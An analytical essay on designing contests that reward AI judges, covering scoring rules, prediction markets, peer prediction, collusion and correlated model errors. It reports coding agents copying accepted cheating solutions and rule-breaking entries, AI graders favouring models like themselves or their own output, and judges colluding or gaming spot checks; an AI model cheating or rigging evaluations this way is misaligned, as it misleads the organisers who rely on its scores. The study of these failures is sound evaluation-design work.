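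This incentive is weaker when there are many small projects, because the shares must add up to one and any credit taken from the small projects has to go to another project. Suppose that each of twenty small projects has an independent 40% chance of getting 2% and otherwise gets nothing, while one large project gets the rest. The small projects will get 16% in total on average, and a competitor does best by giving them 14% in total. But its expected score is the same whether it gives each of them 0.7% or gives 2% each to seven picked at random and nothing to the other thirteen.

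Squaring the differences between the shares themselves would make the average share the best answer for every project, but errors on small projects would count for even less than they do now.

### Why a prize for first place favours risky answers

A scoring rule is *proper* if competitors get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower expected score. Suppose a judge reports a probability *y* that a juror will answer yes, and *x* is 1 if the juror does and 0 otherwise. The quadratic rule, 1 − (*y* − *x*)², is strictly proper. A competitor who believes the probability is 80% expects a score of 0.84 by reporting 80%, 0.83 by reporting 90% and 0.80 by reporting 100%. Under the absolute rule, 1 − |*y* − *x*|, the same competitor expects 0.68 by reporting 80% and 0.80 by reporting 100%, so it does best by claiming certainty.

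A proper rule encourages honesty when competitors care about their average score, such as when the organisers pay in proportion to it. A prize for the top score makes them care about beating their rivals instead. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and a rival thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

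Reporting the true probability can even guarantee that a competitor loses. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) imagine an event whose true probability is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win unless she exaggerates too.

Competitors also gain by moving away from a crowd. If three forecasters all predict 0.5 for a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each wins a third of the time. If one of them predicts a slightly lower number, that forecaster wins almost half the time. Deep Funding entrants who start from the same published weights are in a similar position.

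This happens in real contests. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest on predicting college basketball games by modeling both the games and what other entrants would submit, then searching for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proved that competitors can still have reason to misreport their beliefs when there are many events, contrary to what many people expected. Weak competitors exaggerate because they need luck to win, and exaggeration makes their scores more variable. A competitor who is far ahead may instead report cautious answers to protect the lead.

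Suppose two competitors forecast 32 events, each with a 90% chance of going as expected. One knows this, and the other reports 50% every time. If the better competitor reports 90%, it loses when 22 or fewer events go as expected, a chance of about one in 1,200. If it reports 70%, it loses only when 19 or fewer do, a chance below one in 100,000, so it would shift every answer by 20 percentage points to reduce an already small chance of losing.

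Monroe and colleagues also found that two competitors stay roughly honest when both think they can win and neither knows what the other will report. A contest with few spot checks probably comes closer to these conditions than one with thousands, because more competitors have a chance of winning. For distilled human judgement, competitors who are far ahead are therefore a smaller worry than those who are behind and gamble.

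### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. They therefore add a lottery. For each checked item, the organisers draw one of the *m* competitors to receive a point, and competitor *i*'s chance is

1/*m* + (1/*m*) × (*i*'s score − average score of the others)

A proper scoring rule gives each competitor a score from 0 to 1 on each item. A better expected score always means a better chance of winning that item's point, and the competitor with the most points wins, so competitors have no reason to exaggerate.

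This version assumes that competitors learn nothing about one item from the outcome of another. Deep Funding's shares break that assumption, because a single juror influences many of them and they must sum to 1. A simpler version, which averages each competitor's chances over all items and holds a single draw, works for linked items. But with *m* competitors, even a perfect one then wins with a probability of at most 2/*m*, which is 10% when there are 20.

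Both versions add a lot of luck. Suppose one of 20 judges scores 0.9 on average and the others score 0.8. Over 100 checks, the best judge gets about 5.5 points and each of the others gets about 5. The best judge wins the prize about 8% of the time, compared with 5% if the winner were chosen at random.

Adding checks only slowly raises the chance that the winner is close to the best. For 100 competitors, the original analysis needed about a million checked events to guarantee a near-best winner. Frongillo and colleagues showed that the number needed for *m* competitors grows roughly as *m* × log *m*, where the earlier bound had *m*². By their formula, 20 competitors still need about 70,000 checks for a 95% guarantee that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. If everyone were honest, picking the top score would need about 1,200 checks for the same guarantee.

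Another proposed method needs fewer checks but accepts small departures from honesty. The organisers draw the winner at random, and each competitor's odds rise smoothly with its total score, so a small change in one answer has little effect on who is likely to win. Any report far from a competitor's belief then lowers that competitor's chance of winning, and the number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of competitors.

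Organisers of spot checks can also choose a judge by one rule and pay competitors by another. They could use the top-scoring list for the decisions and pay every competitor in proportion to a proper score. Contest organisers like single prizes because they attract more publicity and require fewer payments. Paying everyone also encourages people to enter many times.

### Paying for a share of the best mixture

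If a contest pays every entry according to its score, ten copies of an entry earn ten times as much as one. A prize for first place encourages varied entries instead. Suppose ten people each enter one equally good judge, so each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them adds ten more versions that differ from each other as much as the rivals' judges do, that person has 11 of the 20 entries and wins 55% of the time. Ash's three final entries in the 2026 contest gave between 18.85% and 24.5% of the credit to the 39 projects without published comparisons. Ash trusted one of them most and described the other two as alternate risk profiles.

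Buterin proposed a reward under which exact copies earn nothing extra. The organisers look for the mixture of submitted lists that best fits the jurors' answers, using non-negative weights that add up to one. They divide the prize money in proportion to those weights. In Buterin's toy run with two lists, Claude's list got a weight of 0.199 and Deepseek's got 0.801.

If someone submits Claude's list ten times, the mixture depends only on the total weight of the ten copies, and the best total is still 0.199. So the ten copies together earn only what the single list would have earned.

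These weights measure more than accuracy. If the organisers minimise squared error, the first of two lists gets

(*v*₂ − *c*) / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ − 2*c*)

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the lists' average squared errors and *c* is the average product of their errors. A result below zero means a weight of zero, and a result above one means a weight of one. If Claude's and Deepseek's errors were unrelated, Buterin's numbers would mean that Claude's squared error was four times Deepseek's. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, a squared error only 28% larger would give the same split. A less accurate list can still earn money if it makes different mistakes, which a prize for first place would never pay for.

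Slightly varied copies are harder to deal with. Suppose two equally good lists have unrelated errors, so each gets half the money. If one competitor replaces its list with twenty randomly varied versions, the mixture can use them to fit some of the noise in the sample. By a rough calculation, with 100 checks this raises the competitor's share from 50% to only about 51%, and the gain shrinks with more checks.

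Submitting varied copies of a rival's list is far more profitable. A competitor who obtains the list can submit ten versions with tiny random changes, each with an even chance of fitting the sample slightly better than the original. If at least one does, the best mixture moves the original's weight to the versions that fit better. The chance that all ten fit worse is one in 1,024, so the copier will almost always take the original's reward.

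Blending is even simpler. If Claude's entrant moved its list halfway towards Deepseek's, its weight would double to about 0.4, because the best mixture would need twice as much of the new list to reach the same point. Moving about 80% of the way would give it all the money, though neither change would add any information about what the jurors think.

Sealing the entries until the deadline prevents direct copying, but competitors can still ask the commercial models their rivals probably used and submit a blend of the answers. Organisers could instead combine all the entries into a mixture and pay each competitor according to how much worse it gets without their entries. A copier and the original author would then both earn almost nothing, because the mixture could use either one's entries in place of the other's.

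### Betting instead of prizes

Yeung and colleagues replace the prize with bets. Their market for a project's originality (how much of its value comes from its own work) shows how they handle items that jurors never check.

A trader exchanges $1 for a full set of tokens, one for each project. Suppose there are 45 projects and the jurors check five at random. The tokens for those five pay 20 cents each and the other 40 pay nothing, so the full set is always worth $1. The trader can split any project's token into an UP token and a DOWN token. If the jurors check the project and rate its originality at 0.8, UP pays 80% of the 20 cents, or 16 cents, and DOWN pays the other 4 cents.

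Suppose that the market puts a project's originality at 0.6 and a trader thinks the jurors would say 0.8. The trader buys UP tokens, paying 0.6 of a project token for each. If the jurors check the project and agree with the trader, each UP token pays 16 cents and cost the equivalent of 12. If they don't check it, the UP token and what the trader paid for it are both worthless, so the trader neither gains nor loses. Traders who don't know what the jurors will check should therefore bet on every project as if the jurors were going to check it.

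The design also makes up for the low chance of a check. Jurors have a one in nine chance of checking a project, so a project token worth about 2.2 cents beforehand pays nine times as much, 20 cents, if they check it. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes the same correction in a market on whether scientific findings will replicate. If organisers attempt to replicate 5% of the studies, they multiply the payoffs on those studies by 20.

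Yeung and colleagues say that betting solves the problem of duplicate entries, which is largely right for traders who use their own money. Ten accounts with $100 each can buy the same tokens at the same prices as one account with $1,000, and if two versions of a model disagree, they will partly bet against each other.

Giving traders free money restores their incentive to enter under several identities. The organisers of Deep Funding's trial market gave ten model builders a subsidy to trade with, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. In its film experiment, Kleros gave $25 in trading credit to people who had registered as verified humans or held a token from an Ethereum conference. With such a credit, every extra identity is worth $25, so the organisers have to verify identities again. Without subsidies, though, someone with a good model and no savings earns very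 little.

Betting also rewards speed. Suppose a project's share trades at 1% and the jurors will eventually set it at 3%. A trader with a rough model who arrives first can buy until the price reaches 2.5%, and a trader with a perfect model who arrives the next day can profit only from the last half a percentage point. Gasquez warns that good modellers may stay away because entering early matters more than having a good model. In a contest, both traders would get a score for their whole list.

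Project teams may also want to trade. In the $350,000 round, the market's weights set how much each project gets, so raising a project's share by one percentage point brings it $3,500. A team profits if it can keep its project's price up until the market closes and loses less on its bets than it gains in funding. Gasquez lists this kind of last-minute trading as an open problem. Gitcoin, which runs the funding programme, lets evaluators overrule the market if they suspect manipulation.

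### When prices decide what jurors check

The advice to bet on everything holds only if prices don't influence what gets checked. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, analyses what goes wrong when prices do have an influence. Suppose a manager must hire one of two developers and uses a market to estimate how likely each is to finish a project on time. The market prices imply a 60% chance for A and 80% for B. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%.

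If the expert honestly raises A's forecast to 70%, the manager hires B, so nobody finds out how A would have done and the expert earns nothing. The expert does better by also pushing B's forecast below 70%, because the manager then hires A and the expert expects to profit from having improved A's forecast.

Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is strictly the best policy for each trade only if every option has some chance of being chosen, however badly the market rates it. The organisers must also divide each payment by the chosen option's chance of being chosen. An option chosen 1% of the time needs payments 100 times as large, so the organisers' worst possible loss grows as that chance shrinks.

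*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that a manager who chooses at random must sometimes take an option that is forecast to be worse. Choosing spot checks at random does much less harm, because at worst a juror spends a few minutes on a dull item.

Sealed entries can also help. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, a fixed selection rule can keep people honest if they all report at once without seeing each other's reports, because each person thinks any option might still be chosen. This gives some support for checking the items on which sealed entries disagree, but it doesn't extend to markets with public prices, where participants can see what others have reported.

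The prices in Kleros's film experiment were public, and they determined three of the five films that Lesaege watched. He rated each film as a percentile of all the films he had rated. A random draw from the other 13 films gave every film some chance of being watched. A bet on a film outside the top three had roughly a one in 13 chance of counting, unless Lesaege picked the film, but it paid no extra to make up for those odds.

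This discouraged traders from correcting the prices of overrated films. *Bacurau* closed third, at 67. A trader who thought it deserved 30 would want to bet against it, but only as long as it stayed in the top three, because otherwise the bet would probably be void. The fifth film closed at 61, so the fourth closed between 61 and 67. The trader could therefore lower *Bacurau*'s price by six points at most before it fell out of the top three.

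Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) reports the results of a market that had 113 participants and closed in April 2026.

| Film | How it was selected | Market's prediction | Lesaege's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | price | 71 | 27 |
| *Alien* | price | 70 | 23 |
| *Bacurau* | price | 67 | 30 |
| *Judge Dredd* | at random | 54 | 37 |
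| *Demolition Man* | Lesaege's choice | 61 | 76 |

The market's predictions were off by an average of 43 points for the three films that prices selected and 16 points for the other two. Either the incentive problem or the winner's curse would produce this pattern. But the film-rating site Criticker, whose predictions didn't depend on the bets, was off by 49 points on the same three films. Much of the market's error may come from Lesaege disliking films that most people admire. Kleros adds that Lesaege is more likely to remember and rate films he liked, which lowers the percentile of a newly watched film.

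Across the five films, the market's average error was 32 points and Criticker's was 38. Kleros calls this difference "a real signal, not noise", but five films are too few to show that. Predicting 50 for every film would have given an average error of 22. On Kleros's measure of ranking error, the market was off by an average of 2.4 places, the maximum for five films. The best predictor was Lesaege's ChatGPT account, which had a record of his preferences and past ratings and missed by 19 points.

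For the second round, Lesaege chose the candidate films himself. This should reduce the bias from asking about films he wouldn't normally watch, but traders can still protect a high price if prices decide which films he rates. Kleros could use the prices to recommend films to him but settle the bets only on films drawn at random.

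## Collusion and shared errors

Prizes and bets rely on competitors working against each other, but sometimes competitors would earn more by working together. Two judges can give the same answer because their builders agreed on it, because one copied the other, or because both happened to make the same mistake. The organisers can't tell which by looking only at the answers.

Scoring judges against human labels removes the simplest reason to collude. If two judges both say yes and the juror says no, both lose the point, so agreement alone earns nothing on a checked item. A judge can still gain by copying, because a copied answer scores as well as the original. An unchecked item has no human label, so if every judge agrees on it, the organisers can't tell whether the judges are right, corrupt or wrong in the same way.

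### Agreements about unchecked items

In the earlier example with a hundred checks per million items, the organisers paid $1,000 for each right answer on a checked item. A competitor who deliberately gives one wrong answer therefore loses at most 10 cents on average. A project that stands to gain $50 from that answer can offer a bribe larger than the expected loss. Even 200 false answers would probably escape notice, because the chance that any of them falls among the hundred checks is about 2%.

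A corrupt judge can bias the results without accomplices if it wins the competition, but collusion makes a corrupt winner more likely. Among 20 equally good judges, the chance that a corrupt one wins is 5% if one is corrupt and 50% if ten are in a ring. A ring is also harder to detect. When a single judge favours a project on 200 items, the other judges will mostly disagree with it on those items, and organisers who check disagreements will find them. If all the leading judges belong to the ring, they will agree on those items, so there will be no disagreement among them to check.

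The sampling rate strongly affects whether organisers can detect collusion, though it hardly affects how precisely they can measure accuracy. At 10%, jurors would check about 20 of the 200 items, and 20 mistakes that all favour one project would be hard to attribute to chance.

Organisers could also publish every judge's answers after the contest and let people challenge them. A project that lost money through a false comparison knows which comparison to challenge, whereas a random sample would include it only by chance. The betting version of Deep Funding already lets people pay to have an item evaluated. Labels from challenges shouldn't count towards the judges' scores, though, because people will mostly challenge answers that hurt them.

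### Copying

The payout for an exact copy depends on how the organisers divide the prize. Copying does more damage when the original is bad. In OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, for example, coding agents copied entries that broke the rules.

AI agents may often copy cheating that they have seen accepted. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments by Sumer Vaid with 20,111 agents from six leading AI models. After seeing a cheating solution that had been accepted, 94% of the coding agents copied it. The behaviour carried over to new problems and persisted after rejection.

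In a contest, a high place on a public leaderboard acts like acceptance because it shows other competitors' agents that a method works. Organisers can prevent agents from seeing such examples by keeping entries sealed until the deadline. If they want competitors to learn from each other, they can publish the entries that followed the rules between rounds.

### Hidden test questions

Crowdsourcing companies checked large amounts of work against small numbers of known answers long before anyone ran AI judging contests. An employer who wants workers to label 100,000 photographs first has experts label a few of them. The platform mixes these *gold questions* into each worker's queue without marking them and stops giving work to people who get too many wrong.

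A few test questions can screen out most careless workers, but choosing between good judges takes far more checks. Suppose workers must get at least seven out of ten yes-or-no questions right. Someone who guesses passes about 17% of the time, and someone who is right on 90% of questions passes about 99% of the time. With 20 questions and the same 70% standard, the guesser passes only about 6% of the time.

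Gold questions also cost money, because experts have to write the answers and the employer pays workers to answer questions whose answers it already has. Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower tried to reduce this cost in *Programmatic Gold* (2011). Their software made new test questions automatically by putting known kinds of errors into records known to be correct. This also let them tell workers about particular mistakes immediately. They reported better results overall with less manual work. Some of that improvement may have come from the feedback rather than from removing bad workers, and a contest that keeps its spot checks hidden doesn't get this training effect.

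Gold questions are vulnerable to collusion because employers reuse them. An ordinary photograph may need labels from three workers, while a platform with only 50 gold questions has to show each one to hundreds of workers. Platforms commonly show each person a given gold question only once, so no individual worker would notice the reuse, but a group can detect it by comparing the questions its members have seen.

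*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes a system that pools information from many workers and flags the questions most likely to be tests. The system worked on real data from a popular crowdsourcing platform, and it still worked when the employer varied the questions at random or generated them by program, as CrowdFlower had done. An earlier paper on the same attack, *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2019), reports that the most common countermeasures are ineffective in practice.

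Checco and colleagues found that workers did not use the system to cheat as much as one might expect. They spent more time on the questions flagged as tests but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work went up. However, this extra care makes their scores on the test questions overstate how well they do on everything else. That may not matter to an employer who only wants decent labels, but it would matter to the organisers of a judging contest, who use the scores to decide which judge gets the power.

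Distilled human judgement avoids the main version of this attack. Every judge answers every item exactly once, so checked items don't appear more often than others. If the organisers draw the sample only after all the entries are in, competitors can't work out which items will be checked, even by cooperating.

That protection disappears if the organisers reuse checked items across rounds, or if they show scores during the contest and competitors compare them. Jurors and competitors can also talk to each other. In Deep Funding, they come from the same small community, and several jurors maintain projects that the contest funds. If a competitor whose judge is right on 80% of items learns the jurors' answers to ten of the 100 checks, its expected score rises to 82%, the same gain as an honest competitor would get by improving its judge's accuracy by two percentage points.

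### Paying judges to agree with one another

Using the judges to check each other could save scarce juror time. Economists and computer scientists have developed many ways to do this, known as *peer prediction*. The organisers reward each judge according to how its answers compare with those of other judges, so no juror has to look at the item. These methods are meant to make honesty the best strategy for a judge that expects the others to answer honestly.

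In the simplest version, two judges each get $1 for every item on which they agree. The correct answer is yes for half of the items. A judge that works carefully is right on 80% of items, errs independently of the other judge, and spends 10 cents per item. A judge can also say yes to everything, which costs nothing. The table gives each judge's average earnings per item in cents, with judge 1 first.

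| | Judge 2 works carefully | Judge 2 always says yes |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1 works carefully** | 58, 58 | 40, 50 |
| **Judge 1 always says yes** | 50, 40 | 100, 100 |

Two careful judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 68% of items. If judge 2 is careful, judge 1 earns 58 cents by being careful and 50 cents by always saying yes. Both judges being careful is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Both always saying yes is also an equilibrium, and it pays them far more. Game theorists call this an *uninformative equilibrium* because the answers don't depend on the items.

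Later methods remove the reward for always giving the same answer by subtracting the agreement that would occur even between answers to different items. A judge earns $1 if its answer to an item matches the other judge's answer to the same item, and loses $1 if its answer to a second item matches the other judge's answer to a third. Two judges who always say yes earn nothing, because they agree as often on different items as on the same one.

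This helps only if the judges have nothing else to coordinate on. Suppose both say yes when a project's name begins with a letter from A to M, as half of the names do, and no otherwise. They agree on every project, but their answers to different projects match only half the time.

| What both judges do | Pay for agreement | Pay for agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 58 cents | 8 cents |
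| Always say yes | 100 cents | 0 cents |
| Go by the first letter of the name | 100 cents | 50 cents |

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that a better payment formula can't solve this problem in general. In their main example, students grade each other's essays. A student can read an essay properly or glance at its length, formatting and grammar, and other students who glance will see the same things. Payments depend only on the reports, which don't reveal which of these the students did. For any payment formula that doesn't rely on knowing in advance how the honest answers will be distributed, some easily observed cue will follow the same pattern as the honest answers. Reporting that cue earns exactly the same payment as honest work for less effort, so everyone is better off doing it.

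People don't always find these equilibria. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants answered truthfully under peer prediction, and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

Human workers who want to collude have to find a shared cue and trust each other to use it. AI judges already have one that is obvious and easy to obtain: the answer a popular commercial model gives to a plain question. Competitors who each run the same model with little extra work will agree with one another without any contact.

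### Adding spot checks to peer prediction

A natural compromise is to have jurors check some items and use peer prediction for the rest. Gao and colleagues compared how many checks this approach and a simpler scheme need to make honest work attractive. In the simpler scheme, the organisers pay for matching the juror on checked items and the same fixed amount for every unchecked one.

In the example, peer prediction makes things worse, even though it uses information that the plain scheme ignores. Suppose that a juror replaces the other judge on checked items, with the same correction for chance. A careful judge then earns an average of 30 cents per checked item, and a judge who goes by the first letter earns nothing. If jurors check a share *p* of the items, careful work earns an average of 30*p* cents per item and costs 10 cents, so under the plain scheme it covers its cost when jurors check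 at least a third of the items.

With peer prediction on the unchecked items, a group of careful judges earns

30*p* + 18(1 − *p*) − 10

cents each per item, while a group that goes by the first letter earns 50(1 − *p*). The careful group does better only if jurors check at least 68% of the items. The organisers have to check twice as many because their own payments for agreement reward the judges for ignoring the items. Paying a hundred times as much for matching a juror lowers both numbers, to about 0.3% and 1.4%, but the plain scheme still needs far fewer checks.

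The general theorem is that adding peer prediction requires at least as much checking as plain spot checks do if there is a lazy equilibrium that rewards everyone more than honesty when work is free and nobody checks. Plain spot checks also make honest work each judge's best choice whatever the others do, while peer prediction does so only for judges who expect the others to work honestly too. Gao and colleagues showed that every general-purpose peer-prediction method they knew of meets the theorem's condition, though some of the proofs require particular scoring rules. They had also used the plain scheme to grade a large class over three years and report that it worked well.

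The result depends on several assumptions:

- Payments cost the organisers nothing, as with grades or points.
- A judge uses the same approach on every item, though it may choose that approach at random.
- The lazy cue is free, all judges see the same cue, and it has nothing to do with the right answer. Gao and colleagues say that their results extend to cues that are partly informative and cost something.
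- The jurors' answers may be noisy but not biased.
- Organisers decide what to check without looking at the answers.

The first assumption fails in a contest for money, although the plain scheme can pay nothing for unchecked items without weakening the incentive. The last assumption may leave the most room for improvement. Gao and colleagues suggest that organisers could catch lazy agreement with fewer checks overall by checking more often when the answers look suspicious. A group that always says yes would be easy to spot this way, but a group that relies on the same commercial model would produce answers that look sensible.

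Others have tried to use peers without creating the lazy equilibrium. In a 2015 method that Gao and colleagues discuss, Luca de Alfaro and colleagues arrange students in a tree. Teachers check the students at the top, and everyone else earns marks for agreeing with the students in the layer above. The checks give the top students a reason to be honest, which gives the next layer a reason, and so on down, so honesty is the only equilibrium. Naman Goel and Boi Faltings proposed something similar for crowdsourcing in *Deep Bayesian Trust* (2019). They give test questions to only a few workers and infer the accuracy of the rest by comparing them with those few.

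Peer prediction saves labels when each person sees only a small part of the list, because without it every student or worker would need separate checks. In distilled human judgement, every judge answers every item, so the same hundred juror answers can score twenty judges or two thousand, and peer prediction saves far fewer labels.

### How alike the mistakes of AI models are

Agreement between honest judges would still be good evidence if their mistakes were independent. When two judges are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items and make independent mistakes, an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time. Two large studies from 2025 show that language models' mistakes are far from independent.

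Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened 42% of the time in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%. Every pair in the larger group and 97.5% of pairs in the smaller one agreed more often than chance.

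Having the same maker or design explains some of this. With other factors held constant, models in the larger group agreed on about 7 percentage points more of their shared mistakes if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more if they had the same underlying architecture. In the smaller group, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a competitor who picks models from different companies may still end up with near-duplicates.

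Part of the agreement probably comes from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who know a subject fairly well would also tend to fall for the same ones. The cause makes little difference to an organiser, because a vote won't correct a mistake that all the judges make.

This way of measuring similarity doesn't carry over to yes-or-no items, where two judges that are both wrong always give the same answer. There, the question is how often they are wrong on the same items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers both cases:

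κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. For two judges that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items, it is 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of zero means unrelated mistakes, and one means identical answers. The full version of κ also uses the probability each model gives to each answer. For yes-or-no answers from two equally accurate judges, κ is the same as the correlation between their mistakes.

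Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, measured how similar each model was to models from other developers. On both test collections, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty doesn't explain most of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind that competitors are most likely to use as judges.

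Both studies mostly cover models from 2024 and earlier, and they rely on multiple-choice questions with known answers. If the trend has continued, today's models share more of their mistakes, but neither study shows how many more, or whether the same holds for questions such as which of two software projects matters more. Kim and colleagues did include one task that calls for judgement, in which twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The differences between the models' ratings and human ratings were strongly correlated across models.

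They then simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is error.

### AI graders favour judges that resemble them

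Shared mistakes also distort the marks when one AI system grades another, because a grader that makes the same mistake as a judge will mark it as correct. If a grader and a judge are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items and κ is 0.7, they agree on about 90% of items, and that is the judge's mark. A second judge that is right on 85%, with mistakes unrelated to the grader's, gets about 71%.

Goel and colleagues tested this with 9 graders and 39 models on 8,707 questions that can be asked with or without answer choices. Each model answered every question both ways. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each grader. The graders then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

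The average correlation between a model's mark and its similarity to the grader was 0.84. Models similar to a good grader also tend to be accurate, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader, but remained statistically significant for all nine graders. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, gave its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B a mark of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although on the multiple-choice version Qwen2.5-7B was right on 41% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 51%. Nobody has yet tested whether a model's mark falls when it is made less similar to a grader without changing its abilities, so the evidence remains correlational.

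Kim and colleagues found that AI graders marked less accurate models too generously, especially those from the same company, and marked models more accurate than themselves too harshly. An organiser who lets an AI grader choose the winner on items no human has checked would therefore tend to choose the judge that most resembles the grader.

### Preference for their own work

Many contest items, such as grant applications and project descriptions, contain AI-written text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng gave early evidence that language models score their own text higher than other text that people consider equally good.

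It is hard to show that a model is biased when it prefers its own answer, because that answer may be better. Epoch AI, a research group, has evidence of bias from a case where the model's answer was worse. Its researchers give AI models tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grade the results by the standard they apply to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard on these tasks, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A competitor who uses one of these models to compare applications could therefore favour the ones that the same model wrote.

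Greater ability doesn't seem to reduce a model's bias towards its own output. Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models in 2026 and found that more advanced ones were no less biased and sometimes more so, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

The trigger for this preference is less clear. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models favoured whichever identity researchers told them they had, even when it was false. *The Quiet Bundling* found no such effect for computer code. In its experiment, Claude and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, graded 25 pieces of code of varying quality, randomly labelled as the work of Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code with its own company's label, and both slightly preferred code labelled as human. Code may leave less room for bias because a grader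 can see whether it works. However, when the same agents wrote programs that used an AI service, they tended to choose their own company's.

Organisers can easily remove authors' names from the items, but a model may still favour its own writing if it recognises its style, or if the same stylistic preference shapes both its writing and its ratings. Human spot checks can reveal this bias, provided that enough of the checked items compare AI-written text with human text. If all the judges use the same model, they will all have the same bias, and the organisers will have no better judge to choose.

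### What ten similar judges are worth

Suppose that organisers average the shares of credit that *m* judges give to a project. The judges' errors are equally large, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. The average is then as precise as the average of

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

judges with independent errors. The table gives this number for different correlations.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges |
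|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Adding judges never raises the effective number of independent judges above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some tasks, since Mania and colleagues measured agreement between image-recognition models that gives a κ of about 0.6. At that correlation, ten judges are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

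Voting on yes-or-no items has the same limit. Ten judges that are each right on 80% of items would reach 98% by majority vote if their mistakes were independent. Suppose all ten get the same 15% of items wrong, perhaps because the descriptions contain planted text, and make independent mistakes on the rest. Each judge is still right on 80% of items overall, but the vote is right on only 85%, and adding more judges of the same kind would not improve it. Three judges with the same 80% accuracy but fully independent mistakes would reach 90%.

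A simple vote also wastes any variety among the judges. If nine judges share a mistake, they outvote a tenth that doesn't make it. Weighting the judges to fit the jurors' answers, as Buterin's mixture does, can give the tenth judge more influence. Goel and colleagues found that different mistakes also help in training. When they trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones that had practised the task, the stronger models gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes.

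However, organisers shouldn't let in a poor judge merely because it is unusual. In the hiring simulation, employers found better applicants when they used the latest model from each company than when they picked models at random, even though the latest models were more alike.

When judges share mistakes, a contest gains less from choosing the best judge, as well as from combining several. Two judges that disagree on 5% of yes-or-no items can't differ in accuracy by more than 5 points. If the entries show that no two judges disagree on more than 2% of the items, the contest can improve on a randomly chosen entry by at most 2 points, and the jurors' time may be better used elsewhere. However, choosing the wrong judge loses little accuracy when the judges are similar, and similarity also slows overfitting on a leaderboard.

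When judges are selected using human labels, a judge gains the most by being right where the others are wrong, as long as the jurors don't make the same mistake. Suppose one of the ten judges corrects its mistakes on the misleading 15% of items. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, and with 100 correct spot checks it will almost always win. Under peer prediction it would earn less than before, because its agreement with each of the others falls from 91% to 76%.

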